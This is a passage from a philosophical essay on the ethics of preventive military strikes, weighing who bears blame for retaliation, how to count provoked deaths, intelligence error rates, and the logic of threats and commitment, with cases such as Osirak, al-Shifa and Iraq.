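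Moore's view seems better in the port case, since the dock workers had no say in the raid. It also fits cases in which a government knew how its enemy would respond. Before NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, its commander, General Wesley Clark, told the US secretary of state that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians in response and that NATO could not prevent it. NATO may still have been right to bomb, but its leaders needed a better answer to that warning than that the Serbs would be the ones attacking civilians.

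Even if the host state was fully to blame, it was not necessarily responsible "alone", because blaming one state does not reduce the other's blame. Ferzan notes that criminal courts can likewise hold both a killer and his accomplice fully accountable.

### Provocateurs

Ferzan writes about the person who provokes an attack and then wants to plead self-defence. She first distinguishes provocateurs from initial aggressors. An initial aggressor, such as a man who points a gun at another and threatens to shoot, may not resist when his victim uses force to stop him. A provocateur does something short of an attack. In an example Ferzan takes from an American judge, a white supremacist shouts racial abuse at the funeral of a black civil rights leader. Enraged mourners rush at him, and he draws a concealed gun and kills several of them. The mourners had no right to attack him, but most people would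 still deny him a plea of self-defence.

Ferzan explains this by saying the man who provoked the mourners started the fight. He knew he was creating a risk of violence and had no justification for it, so he lost the right to complain of that violence or to resist it. The mourners still wronged him by attacking.

She sets limits on this loss of rights. The provocateur must have been aware of the risk, so someone who uses an insult without knowing what it means keeps the right of self-defence. A provocateur who was aware of the risk loses that right only against the kind of reprisal he foresaw. The risk must also have been unjustified. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman for leaving her house, she may go out, knowing that he will shoot, and may defend herself when he does. Otherwise the most violent people could take away everyone else's freedom just by making threats.

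The bully is the best example for defenders of preventive strikes, who will say that a state may remove a danger even if a violent neighbour has threatened revenge. But bombing an enrichment plant needs its own justification because, unlike walking out of one's front door, it does harm. The strength of that justification depends partly on what the host state did to create the danger, which the next section discusses. If the raid was unjustified, the striking state was an aggressor, and the host state could defend itself against it. The striking state was also a provocateur of any violence that went beyond defence. Ferzan allows that one person can be both in the same fight.

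Ferzan's account applies only partly to states. A provocateur loses his own rights, and perhaps the leaders who ordered an unjustified raid lose some of theirs. The dock workers lose none, and neither do children who live near the striking state's air bases. If Ferzan is right, the striking state's government may have no standing to complain about a reply, but the reply can still wrong that state's people.

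A government might also want to be attacked, because retaliation would give it an excuse for a larger war. Ferzan discusses a similar case from the film *Death Wish*, in which Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that he can shoot the muggers who attack him. She thinks this is wrong because he takes over the state's job of punishing criminals. That objection is weaker between states, which have no police force to call, and she says she might reconsider where the legal order does not function. But a government that sets out to provoke a war endangers thousands of other people, whereas Bronson's character mainly endangers himself and his attackers.

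### Four replies to the same raid

The table compares different replies to the same raid to show the effect of the host state's choice. The raid was unjustified, and its planners had good reason to expect retaliation.

| Host state's reply | Is the reply wrong? | Is the striking state to blame for the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles at the air bases, to stop further raids | No | Yes, and the host state is not |
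| Months of attacks on the armed forces after the raids have ended | Yes, where it goes beyond defence | Yes, for as much of the excess as it should have foreseen |
| Missiles at the port, to kill civilians | Yes | Yes, if it should have expected attacks of that kind |
| A nuclear weapon on a city | Yes, gravely | Yes, if it had reason to think that the host state had such a weapon and might use it |

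If the retaliating state responds excessively, the first attacker can regain a right of self-defence, as Georgia did in 2008. According to TalksOnLaw, some American states have a similar rule for a person who starts a fight without deadly force and is met with deadly force. But the first attacker is still responsible for starting the fight, even after regaining the right to defend itself.

Retaliation can also become easier to foresee as a war goes on. By the time Israel hit the South Pars gas field on 18 March 2026, Iran had already attacked energy sites in the Gulf after earlier strikes. Iran was fully responsible for hitting Ras Laffan in reply, but Israel would find it much harder to claim that it could not have foreseen such an attack than it would have on 28 February.

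Foresight is harder to judge in the nuclear case. If the host state had hidden a finished bomb and no intelligence service suspected it, the striking state could fairly say that it had not expected a nuclear reply. But a government that bombs a weapons programme usually says that its enemy is close to having a bomb and would use it. A government that believes this has reason to expect a nuclear reply. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the other country would start any nuclear exchange, which a later section examines, therefore identifies who would fire first but does not settle who else would be to blame.

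### Must a state count the deaths its enemy will cause?

Before striking, a government has to ask whether the deaths in an enemy's wrongful retaliation count against striking at all. Philosophers treat this as a question of proportionality, by which they mean that a war is wrong if it does too much harm for the good it achieves. This is broader than the legal test of how much force a defence requires.

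Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), begins with cases in which another person's choice seems to make a difference. Suppose a state with a just cause for war knows that enemy fanatics will launch suicide attacks. It is hard to believe that the bombers' own deaths could make the war disproportionate. Or suppose a state resists an invasion from the east, and its western neighbours, impressed by the value of a strong army, start an arms race and eventually fight each other. Most people would not say the first state should have surrendered to prevent their war.

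But Hurka thinks it would be a mistake to ignore every harm that depends on an enemy's wrongful choice. An enemy who resists a just war acts wrongly, so he would be responsible for all the harm that follows from his resistance, and almost no harm would be left to weigh in the proportionality test. Hurka's example is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The invasion gave NATO a just cause, but most people think going to war would have been horribly wrong because it would have risked a global nuclear war. If deaths from Soviet nuclear weapons didn't count because the Soviet Union chose to use them, NATO's decision to go to war would not have been objectionable.

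Hurka considers several positions between fully counting harms that result from someone else's later choice and not counting them at all. One would give a harm less weight only when the victim made that choice, as a suicide bomber does, or when the enemy's choice merely affected how much damage the attacker's own act did. For example, the enemy government might fail to repair water plants that the attacker bombed. A missile fired in reply is a new process that does new harm, so on this view the deaths it causes count in full. Hurka finds no decisive argument for any of these positions and leaves the question open.

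In *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism* (2012), Saba Bazargan, who now writes as Saba Bazargan-Forward, names the three main views on how to weigh "collaterally enabled harms". These are harms that the enemy will commit against our will if we fight and would not commit otherwise. The Permissive View does not count these harms, the Restrictive View does not discount them merely because someone else chose to commit them, and the Intermediate View gives them reduced weight.

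Bazargan objects that the Permissive View gets simple choices badly wrong. Suppose we can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by doing something that will lead somebody else to kill a million. The Permissive View requires the second option, because the million deaths do not count against that option.

The Restrictive View, which Bazargan attributes to Jeff McMahan, has the opposite problem. The Allies could have avoided much of the killing in the Second World War by giving Germany what it wanted. If every death that Germany caused in resisting them counts in full, even that war might have been disproportionate. Counting those deaths in full would also mean that a murderous government could make any war against it wrong by promising enough massacres. Someone who accepts the Restrictive View could reply that a state must sometimes put up with a wrong if the alternative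 is too many innocent deaths, which is roughly what most people think about Czechoslovakia.

The Intermediate View, which Bazargan calls the view of common sense, avoids both results, but it does not specify how much less a provoked death should count. Nobody has a good argument for counting it as half a death rather than a third or nine-tenths. The discount can also seem insulting to the dock workers, whose lives are worth the same whoever fires the missile. Defenders of the view can reply that they are discounting the attacker's responsibility, not the value of the lives, though the workers would probably take little comfort from that.

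Bazargan also argues that no single discount is right for every case. A police force has a special duty to protect the public, so it may not release one serial killer to catch another, even if this would save lives overall. An occupying army has a similar duty to local people. If its presence leads insurgents to murder them, it must give those deaths at least as much weight as the deaths it causes itself as a side effect. An explicit promise can create such a duty too. In October 2025, Trump signed an executive order committing the United States to defend Qatar. If Bazargan is right, American planners could not discount deaths there just because Iran would be the one firing.

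### A worked example

Suppose a government is certain that its strike will save 1,000 people whom the host state would otherwise kill. It is also certain that the strike will kill 200 bystanders and that the host state's wrongful reply will kill 1,200 more people. For simplicity, assume the strike is proportionate only if the number of people saved is greater than the weighted number killed.

| Weight given to each provoked death | Deaths counted | Verdict |
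|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 + 1,200 = 1,400 | Disproportionate |
| Half | 200 + 600 = 800 | Proportionate |
| None | 200 | Proportionate |

The rows describe the same facts and differ only in how much weight they give to provoked deaths. The strike fails if each provoked death counts for more than two-thirds of a death that the striking state causes directly, and it passes if each counts for less.

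Other assumptions can also change the result. Suppose half of the 1,200 victims live in a country the striking state has promised to defend. On Bazargan's view, those 600 deaths count in full. If the other 600 count at half weight, the total is 1,100 and the strike fails. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits. If the 200 direct deaths count double and all 1,200 provoked deaths count at half weight, the total is exactly 1,000, and the strike just fails on the simple rule above.

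A real government would not be sure that the enemy would retaliate. If it thought the chance was one in two, the expected number of provoked deaths would be 600, and the strike would pass even if those deaths counted in full. But it should be careful about halving the figure again because the enemy is free to choose peace. The estimate of one in two already allows for that. Discounting the deaths further would need a separate argument about responsibility.

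Nuclear retaliation can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance of a reply that kills a million people adds 10,000 expected deaths. Even if each of those counts for only a tenth as much as a direct death, they add the equivalent of 1,000 deaths to the 200 direct ones, and the strike fails even without counting deaths from conventional missiles.

It is also inconsistent to give provoked deaths no weight at all. The strike saves 1,000 people whom the host state would otherwise have chosen to kill, so the case for attacking already relies on predicting the enemy's wrongful choices. The striking state cannot then ignore the wrongful choices that it predicts its attack will provoke.

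The example also assumes that the strike has a just cause. Hurka denies that a preventive strike has one. He thinks that disarming a dangerous state can be one of the aims of a war justified on other grounds but cannot justify starting it, so he calls the raid on Osirak wrong. On his view, a strike against a merely distant danger is ruled out before anyone weighs its harms and benefits.

### Judging before and after

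An inquiry after the war into the deaths at the port would start with the people in the host state who chose to attack it. It could reasonably judge them more harshly than the planners of the raid, because the host state killed the dock workers on purpose, while the striking state only accepted the risk that someone would.

Before the raid, planners have no reason to leave the dock workers out of their estimates just because the enemy would be guilty of killing them. Hurka distinguishes a war's actual effects from those that were likely on the evidence leaders had when they decided. A government that ignored an even chance of 1,200 deaths acted wrongly even if the host state unexpectedly did nothing. If Israel's planners had no good reason in 1981 to expect Iraq's restraint, the lack of retaliation after the Osirak raid doesn't show that they took proper care. Conversely, an atrocity that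 nobody could have expected should not count against leaders who carefully looked for such risks.

Even Gewirth, who clears Abrams of all responsibility for the terrorists' bomb, holds that Abrams or the authorities must try to talk to the terrorists, search for the bomb and look for another way out. The equivalent duties for a state considering a raid are to estimate the likely retaliation, look for a less provocative way to remove the danger, and protect the people most likely to be hit.

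The first attacker's duty continues after its attack. Ferzan gives the example of Shakespeare's Iago, whose lies drive Othello to kill Desdemona. If Iago can still stop Othello, he must, because he put Desdemona in danger. In the same way, a state whose unjustified raid has put a neighbour's port in danger owes that neighbour air defence and warning. It also has a strong reason to end its raids if that would stop the retaliating state's missiles.

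## How much blame falls on the state that runs the dangerous activity?

In the five-step example, the host state chose to build the enrichment plant, knew that its neighbours feared it, and could have stopped work. Defenders of preventive strikes say that this choice makes the host state largely to blame for what follows. Whether they are right depends on what the host state owed its neighbours, what it meant to do with the plant, and whether the plant was dangerous at all, since the striking state may be wrong about the danger.

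### What a state owes its neighbours

A state may not let people use its territory in ways that injure other states. The best-known authority is an arbitration over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphurous fumes drifted over the border and damaged farms in Washington State. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and rulings, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for the damage done since 1932. In 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the harm is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. It let the smelter keep operating, with limits on its fumes.

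The duty also covers dangers that someone else has created. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than forty sailors. In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about them. The court held that Albania, by warning nobody, had broken every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of others (quoted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016).

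In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities that could cause serious physical harm across a border. Under these articles, a state should require a permit for such an activity, assess the risk, tell the neighbours who might suffer and consult them about precautions. The state's duty is to take proper care, and it must take more care when the danger is greater. Whether a disaster happens doesn't show whether the state met this duty, because luck also affects the outcome.

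These rules deal with leaks and explosions better than with the production of weapons. A state might follow all of them when running a nuclear weapons factory and still violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A host state that breaks its duty of care must stop the breach and pay for any damage. The injured state may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but countermeasures may not include force. Britain lost part of the Corfu case for this reason, even though Albania's breach was proven and had killed people. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes. Britain argued that it needed the mines as evidence, but the court held that the operation violated Albanian sovereignty, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

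Peaceful remedies can be weak, however. No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union after the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout across Europe in 1986. A neighbour that expects a similar outcome may not find the law very reassuring. But this is a moral argument for force, and it has to answer moral objections.

### Attacking before an attack

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a state need not always wait until an attack is imminent, but he rejects preventive war. He requires a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy has shown an intention to do harm, its preparations have made that intention a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. His main example of a justified first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. He objects that if the danger is still only prospective, the attacker kills soldiers "engaged in entirely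 legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

Walzer was thinking of armies, which are easy to see when they mass on a border. But a few people can prepare a nuclear weapon underground, and by the time their preparations are obvious it may be too late to interfere. Walzer could answer that enriching uranium far beyond civilian needs also counts as preparation. He would still require evidence of intent, and without it his test would apply to almost every state. In 2003 John Bolton, an American official, defended the invasion of Iraq partly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had kept "a coterie" of nuclear scientists. Henry Shue, a philosopher at Oxford, guessed that at least half the world's governments could be accused of the same thing.

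The 2026 attack on Iran fits Walzer's test poorly. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), the United States and Israel struck when they did because Iran was relatively weak. Attackers can expect an easier war against a weak enemy, but the enemy's weakness makes it harder to argue that waiting would have been disastrous.

David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks what would happen if states generally followed a rule that allowed them to attack whenever fighting now looked better than fighting later. India and Pakistan could each attack the other under this rule. Leaders would rely on forecasts that nobody can test, even after the war. Each government would also worry that its rival was about to invoke the rule, which would give it a reason to attack first.

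Luban still makes a narrow exception for "rogue states" like Hitler's Germany, which advocated aggression, used violence and rearmed openly. Only the state under threat may use the exception, so he doubts that it covered the American invasion of Iraq. The exception also excludes dangers that do not come from the target's deliberate acts.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, agrees that threatening a government already determined to attack cannot turn it into an enemy, although it may make a complacent enemy desperate. He worries more about other governments, which have a new reason to strike first if they do not know who is on the list of rogue states. Vagueness can help a state that wants to deter others, but it is dangerous when a state threatens preventive war. The exception also assumes intelligence good enough to identify the right governments in time. Reichberg and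 Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, written during the June 2025 war, draw on the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius to warn similarly that fear can cause wrongdoing.

Shue's description of Luban as largely defending the Bush administration is unfair, given Luban's doubts about Iraq. Luban can also reply that his criteria depend mainly on a government's public record, which can be assessed without secret intelligence. But governments would apply the criteria to their own enemies. Israel could cite Iran's enriched uranium, support for Hezbollah and calls for Israel's destruction, while Iran could cite Israel's assassinations and air raids. Even if Israel qualified for the exception, the United States would have to show that Iran threatened America too.

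### Can people be liable for an attack they have not made?

Anyone who defends a strike must also explain why the attacker may kill the people at the plant. In the ethics of force, a person is liable to attack if he has lost his claim not to be harmed because he is responsible for a threat. An attack that is necessary and proportionate to stop the threat then does not wrong him. But people at an unfinished plant have attacked nobody, so it is not obvious what could have made them liable.

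McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) addresses the question with two invented cases. In one, a five-year-old has genes that make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer. In the other, you are about to be temporarily paralysed, and your enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you in hospital. The police do not believe you and you cannot escape. McMahan thinks that locking up the child might be permissible, but that it would wrong him and society would owe him compensation. Killing the enemy would not wrong him if nothing else could save you, because the enemy's planning has put you in danger.

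McMahan argues in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* (2012) that a wrongful plan already raises the victim's risk, even if the enemy could still change his mind. He asks why an innocent person should bear even a 10% risk of murder to give the person who created that risk time to reconsider.

This argument works best against the leaders who make the plans, but a preventive war mostly kills soldiers, who may know nothing about the plans. In 2006 McMahan thought that many of these soldiers resembled the child, though he found it somewhat plausible that enlisting could make them liable. By 2012 he had embraced that idea, arguing that soldiers can be liable if they chose to join, would obey an order to fight, and would in fact receive an order to fight an unjust war. He expects most soldiers to obey. An American colonel once told him that the Iraq war was unjust, but that he would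 fight in it as well as he could.

This seems to make liability a matter of luck. Two recruits may join opposing armies for the same honourable reasons, and one becomes a legitimate target because his government secretly plans an invasion. McMahan answers with the case of a conscientious driver who keeps her car in good repair and drives carefully, but loses control in a freak accident. He thinks a pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to save himself, because she chose an activity with a known risk and the pedestrian did not. McMahan applies the same reasoning to the recruit. Anyone who thinks the driver and the pedestrian are equally unlucky will not accept this, and McMahan admits that people disagree about the case.

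If the people attacked are not liable, the attacker has to appeal to necessity, the claim that killing them prevents a much greater evil. McMahan sets a very high standard for this when the killing is intentional. Because the harm from a preventive war is nearly certain and the harm it might avert is speculative, the averted harm would usually have to be close to apocalyptic to justify the war. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice.

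McMahan's best real example of a justified preventive strike, the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, is weaker than he thought. He wrote that the raid killed nobody, but Fuhrmann counts eleven dead. He also compared Iraq to the enemy with the written plan, but Braut-Hegghammer found that in 1981 nobody in Iraq had organised an effort to build a bomb.

### Three kinds of host state

The arguments so far mostly concern a government that means to do harm. A host state can also be dangerous through carelessness or an honest mistake. Suppose the feared activity is a nuclear reactor near the border that really is dangerous.

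| Host state | Is it to blame for the danger? | Is anyone there liable to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants plutonium for bombs, which it means to use on its neighbour | Yes, gravely | The leaders, and those who knowingly help them |
| It has left out an expensive safety system and knows that an accident could kill people across the border | Yes, seriously | The officials who accepted the risk, if it is large enough |
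| It has followed the best advice, but the reactor has a flaw that nobody there could have discovered | No | Perhaps those who chose to run it, on McMahan's view |

Every entry in the last column assumes that force is necessary and proportionate. That is much harder to show for the careless and honest governments than for the hostile one. If inspectors seal the hostile government's reactor, that government may start again elsewhere. The careless government wants electricity and might install the safety system if its neighbour helped to pay for it. The honest one would presumably want to hear about the flaw. Bombing a running reactor could also release the radiation that the neighbour fears.

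A careless government is less to blame than a hostile one, even if both put the same number of lives at risk. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 foreigners amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. The neighbours have as much reason to want protection from that as from a plot with the same odds. But the officials who left out the safety system would be glad if no accident happened, while a plotter whose attempt failed would try again. Luban's exception probably would not cover the officials, because they do not intend the accident.

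The honest government is in the position of the conscientious driver. It might seem to have a better defence than she does, because there is a positive moral reason to supply power to hospitals, whereas her trip to the cinema is merely permissible. McMahan would reply that a justification based on good evidence clears the government of blame, but only one based on the facts can remove its liability, and in fact the reactor was unsafe. Critics think that a person who acted on good evidence keeps her full claim not to be killed. Even on McMahan's view, people with little responsibility have little liability, so the danger would have to be very great before anyone could permissibly kill them.

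If the neighbour presents good evidence of the flaw and the honest government ignores it, that government becomes careless. The government may instead study the evidence and sincerely disagree. Such disagreement is common in disputes over AI research, discussed in a later section.

The three governments also differ in how much they are to blame for escalation. If the hostile one left its neighbour no alternative to a raid, it is to blame for any bystanders' deaths the raid causes. The careless one shares the blame for a raid if it refused reasonable offers to make the reactor safe. The honest one is not to blame for the raid. Any of them would be fully to blame for firing missiles at the port after a raid.

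### Who inside the host state is liable?

A government's guilt does not make its whole population liable. On 13 June 2025 Israel killed nuclear scientists. Just Security reports Israel's claim that they had been advancing Iran's nuclear project. "Advancing the project" could describe an engineer designing a warhead or a physicist who believes he is making reactor fuel. The engineer may be liable if he knows what the warhead is for, while the physicist is closer to the honest government in the table. To be justified, killing either must also reduce the danger, which it may not do if colleagues have the same knowledge.

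McMahan thinks that duress reduces responsibility without removing it, so conscripts guarding the plant are usually less liable than guards who volunteered. Cleaners and cooks seem to have done too little to be liable. A scientist's children are not liable at all, even if the scientist is.

The striking state will rarely know who belongs in which group. McMahan treats this as a question of proportionality, as long as the state aims only at people who are liable. The state must estimate how many others its bombs will kill and decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify those deaths. Even a justified strike wrongs the people it kills who are not liable, and in principle someone owes them compensation.

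### Striking a harmless target

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the nerve agent VX. They relied heavily on a soil sample from near the factory that reportedly contained a chemical used to make VX. People who knew the factory said it was an ordinary producer of medicines, and nobody has since shown publicly that it made nerve gas, though some of the officials still defended the strike years later. The strike killed a night watchman and deprived Sudan of a major source of medicines. The factory's owner sued the United States, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed his case without deciding whether the government had been right.

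The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a far larger mistake. The United States and Britain said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had no such stockpiles and had abandoned its nuclear programme after the Gulf War. Luban thinks that American leaders argued for the war in bad faith. He adds that another government might have made the same case honestly and still been wrong. That government would be less to blame, but the Iraqis it killed would be just as innocent.

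Saddam had contributed to the suspicion. According to the Survey Group, he wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. McMahan argues that someone who bluffs about an attack may lose the right to resist a victim who reasonably believes him. This argument applies only weakly here, because by 2003 Iraq was telling the UN it had no such weapons and was letting inspectors look for them. Even if Saddam lost his own right to resist, that would not show that the conscripts in his army lost theirs, since they had not bluffed anyone.

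### How often would a strike hit a harmless plant?

*Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert, 2006) treats evidence as central to the ethics of preventive war. The share of a government's strikes that hit real threats depends both on the accuracy of its intelligence and on how many of the suspected plants were dangerous to begin with. Intelligence that is 90% accurate therefore doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten strikes will hit real threats.

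Suppose that over many years states suspect 1,000 plants, of which 100 are secretly making weapons. Their intelligence services flag 90% of the weapons plants and 10% of the harmless ones, which comes to 90 of each. If states bomb every flagged plant, half of their strikes will hit harmless plants.

In general, if *p* is the share of suspected plants that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous plants that set off an alarm, and *f* the share of harmless plants that do, then the share of strikes that hit harmless plants is

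*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

The table keeps *d* at 90% and varies the other two.

| Suspected plants that are dangerous | Strikes on harmless plants if *f* is 10% | Strikes on harmless plants if *f* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 2% | 84% | 52% |

These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because governments have attacked too few suspected plants to provide a base rate. They choose targets partly because they have other reasons to suspect them, which should make strikes more accurate than a random search. Using a single soil test to look for nerve gas would be closer to the bottom row, since very few of the world's medicine factories make any.

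If a second intelligence service with the same accuracy checks the 180 alarms independently, it will confirm 81 of the correct ones and 9 of the false ones, so only one strike in ten will hit a harmless plant. But if both services rely on the same informant, the second check may add nothing. American claims about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories depended largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing the story.

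Inspections can also change the odds that a plant is dangerous. Suppose that, after an alarm, there is an even chance that it is, and that inspectors would find a real weapons programme 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the plant is dangerous falls to about 23%. In the months before the invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors found no active weapons programme. This should have made Washington and London less confident that Iraq was dangerous, although it did not prove that Iraq was harmless.

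Stricter standards of evidence make states miss more dangerous plants. In the example, they miss 19 instead of 10 if a second service must agree. These misses are easier to accept when a weapon is still years away, because the neighbours can keep watching and may catch the mistake.

### Answering for a mistake afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed making governments more careful by requiring a state that wanted to strike to first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to an impartial review after the war. If the review found its claims false, the state would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If the review supported them, the states that had opposed the strike would have to help with the costs. If the Council did not approve the strike, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules.

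The reviewers might have little to examine. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, warns that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed. Bombing does not always destroy all the evidence, and the IAEA could still conclude that the building at al-Kibar had been a reactor. Intentions are much harder to check, because reviewers cannot tell from a ruined reactor what a government would have done with its plutonium. A host state can also obstruct the review, as Iran did when it kept inspectors out of its bombed sites after June 2025. The reviewers could count such obstruction against the host state, though a government that has just been bombed has other reasons to keep foreigners out.

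A powerful state also has little obvious reason to agree to the review. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that a government confident in its evidence would gain support by accepting the review, and that refusing would make others suspicious. After the missiles hit al-Shifa, Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, and the United States opposed the request.

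## Do warnings and credible threats shift responsibility?

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, the tanks would burn and Soviet rockets would fly "automatically". He added, "remember it will be your war". Khrushchev was claiming that the West would be responsible for the war because it had been warned. The striking state in the five-step example could likewise argue that the host state chose war by continuing its work after being warned that the enrichment plant would be destroyed.

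### The last clear chance

In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 book chapter, the economist Thomas Schelling explains how a government can make such a threat believable. A threat to start a ruinous war sounds like a bluff because the government would plainly prefer not to carry it out. One remedy is to give up the ability to back down. An enemy may keep advancing on an army that has a bridge behind it, hoping the army will retreat. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack troops who cannot run away.

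Schelling compares this with the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law. Before a collision, there is often a moment when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. He observes that when neither side in a dispute wants a collision, the side that leaves the last clear chance to the other often has the advantage in getting its way. He does not say that the side left with the last chance deserves the blame for a war.

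The doctrine gives little support to Khrushchev's claim. It grew out of *Davies v Mann*, an English case of 1842 in which a wagon driver ran over a donkey that its owner had left on a road with its forefeet tied. Courts then usually awarded nothing to a claimant who had been careless himself, but the judges let the owner recover damages because the driver could still have avoided the donkey. The rule softened this all-or-nothing system and lost most of its purpose once courts began to divide damages according to each side's fault.

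Even in its heyday, the rule did not protect people who had made themselves unable to prevent the harm. In 1916 the Privy Council in London heard an appeal from British Columbia about a wagon whose occupants had driven onto a railway crossing without looking. The driver of an electric railway car saw the wagon but could not stop because the company had sent the car out with defective brakes. The judges held the company liable for the resulting death. It is hard to see why a party that deliberately gives up its ability to stop should be able to pass responsibility to the other side when a careless party cannot.

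A government that sets its rockets to launch automatically is responsible for the launch because it chose the arrangement, though the choice may have been a good one. An army that burns a bridge to defend its own city, for example, has done nothing wrong. An invader who attacks anyway is to blame for the battle because he is an invader, and he would be equally to blame if the bridge were still standing.

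In most disputes over a feared activity, the state making the threat, not the host state, has the last clear chance to avoid a clash. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make an opponent do something. If I park my car across your path, you decide whether to hit it. If you threaten to ram me unless I move, you still decide, unless you are going too fast to stop. A state that orders another to shut down a working plant is like the driver who threatens to ram, because its pilots can turn back until they release their bombs.

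A threat to attack if the host state starts making weapons-grade uranium is closer to the parked car, because nothing happens unless the host state takes a new step. But the striking state's leaders will normally have to order the attack afterwards, and they can decide not to.

### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose the striking state and the host state are in a similar position. The host state stands firm by continuing the work, and the striking state stands firm by attacking if the work continues. If both give way, they reach a compromise worth 0 to each. The first number in each cell is the striking state's payoff and the second is the host state's.

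| | Host state gives way | Host state stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Striking state gives way | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Striking state stands firm | 2, −2 | −10, −10 |

Each state would like to stand firm while the other gives way, but both would rather give way than fight. If the host state thinks the striking state will stand firm with probability *p*, its average payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* from standing firm and −2*p* from giving way. These are equal when *p* is one in five, so the host state will carry on if it thinks an attack is less likely than that, and stop if it thinks an attack is more likely. The game also has an equilibrium in which each state stands firm one time in five, so they go to war one time in twenty-five.

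Now suppose the striking state commits irreversibly to carrying out the raid if the work continues, and the host state knows this. The host state gets −2 if it stops the work and −10 if it continues, so it stops. The striking state gets 2 and there is no war. With these payoffs, the commitment benefits the striking state and makes the world safer than when both sides were guessing.

But the host state may also have committed itself, by scattering the work among commanders with standing orders to continue under any circumstances. If each state commits itself before it learns of the other's commitment, war is certain and each gets −10. Neither has a last clear chance to avoid war, so blame has to depend on what each state knew when it committed itself. Both had a reason to hurry, since the first to commit gains 2 and the one that must adapt loses 2, and hurrying makes it more likely that neither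 will notice the other's commitment.

Chicken does not describe every government's preferences. If the striking state's leaders believe that the plant will produce a bomb that destroys their country, they may prefer war to giving way, and then they would attack even if they had left themselves a way to back down. The payoffs also do not show which side is in the right, since the same payoffs could describe a robber and his victim.

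### Do warnings prevent wars?

The best argument for clear warnings is that they prevent miscalculation. In the game above, a host state that puts the chance of an attack at 10% will carry on. If the striking state has resolved to attack, this leads to a war that the host state would have stopped its activity to avoid. An unmistakable warning corrects the host state's estimate. Schelling thought that when deterrence failed, it was usually because someone believed he saw an option that the American government had neglected to close off. He suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to bring in the Americans.

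Explicit threats have a less encouraging record. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on who is counting and how. Across all coercing states, the stronger side has got what it demanded only 36% of the time. These figures probably understate what threats can do, because they leave out threats that succeed without being spoken. For example, no president has to say that the United States would defend California, because nobody doubts it. Governments also tend to spell out a threat when the other side has already shown signs of resisting.

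Still, the figures matter for responsibility. A government that issues an ultimatum often says it hopes never to carry it out. But if fewer than four in ten such demands succeed even for the stronger side, it should expect to have to choose between attacking and backing down. It cannot treat deaths from an attack as a remote possibility when it decides whether to make the threat.

One reason for the poor record is that coercion can make people angry. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested this with a survey experiment on 1,761 Americans, whom they recruited in February 2016 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over whether American forces could operate in the East China Sea. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of five versions of recent events:

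- no incident;
- a Chinese attack that shot down an American plane and killed its pilot;
- dangerous passes by a Chinese plane that ended in a collision and killed the American pilot;
- the same dangerous passes with a near miss and no deaths;
- the death of an American pilot whose plane crashed in a storm on a routine flight.

Among people who read about the attack, 64% were willing to use force to back the American claim, compared with 40% of those who read about no incident. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27% to 38%. If people only weighed costs, seeing that an opponent was ready to kill should have made them more cautious.

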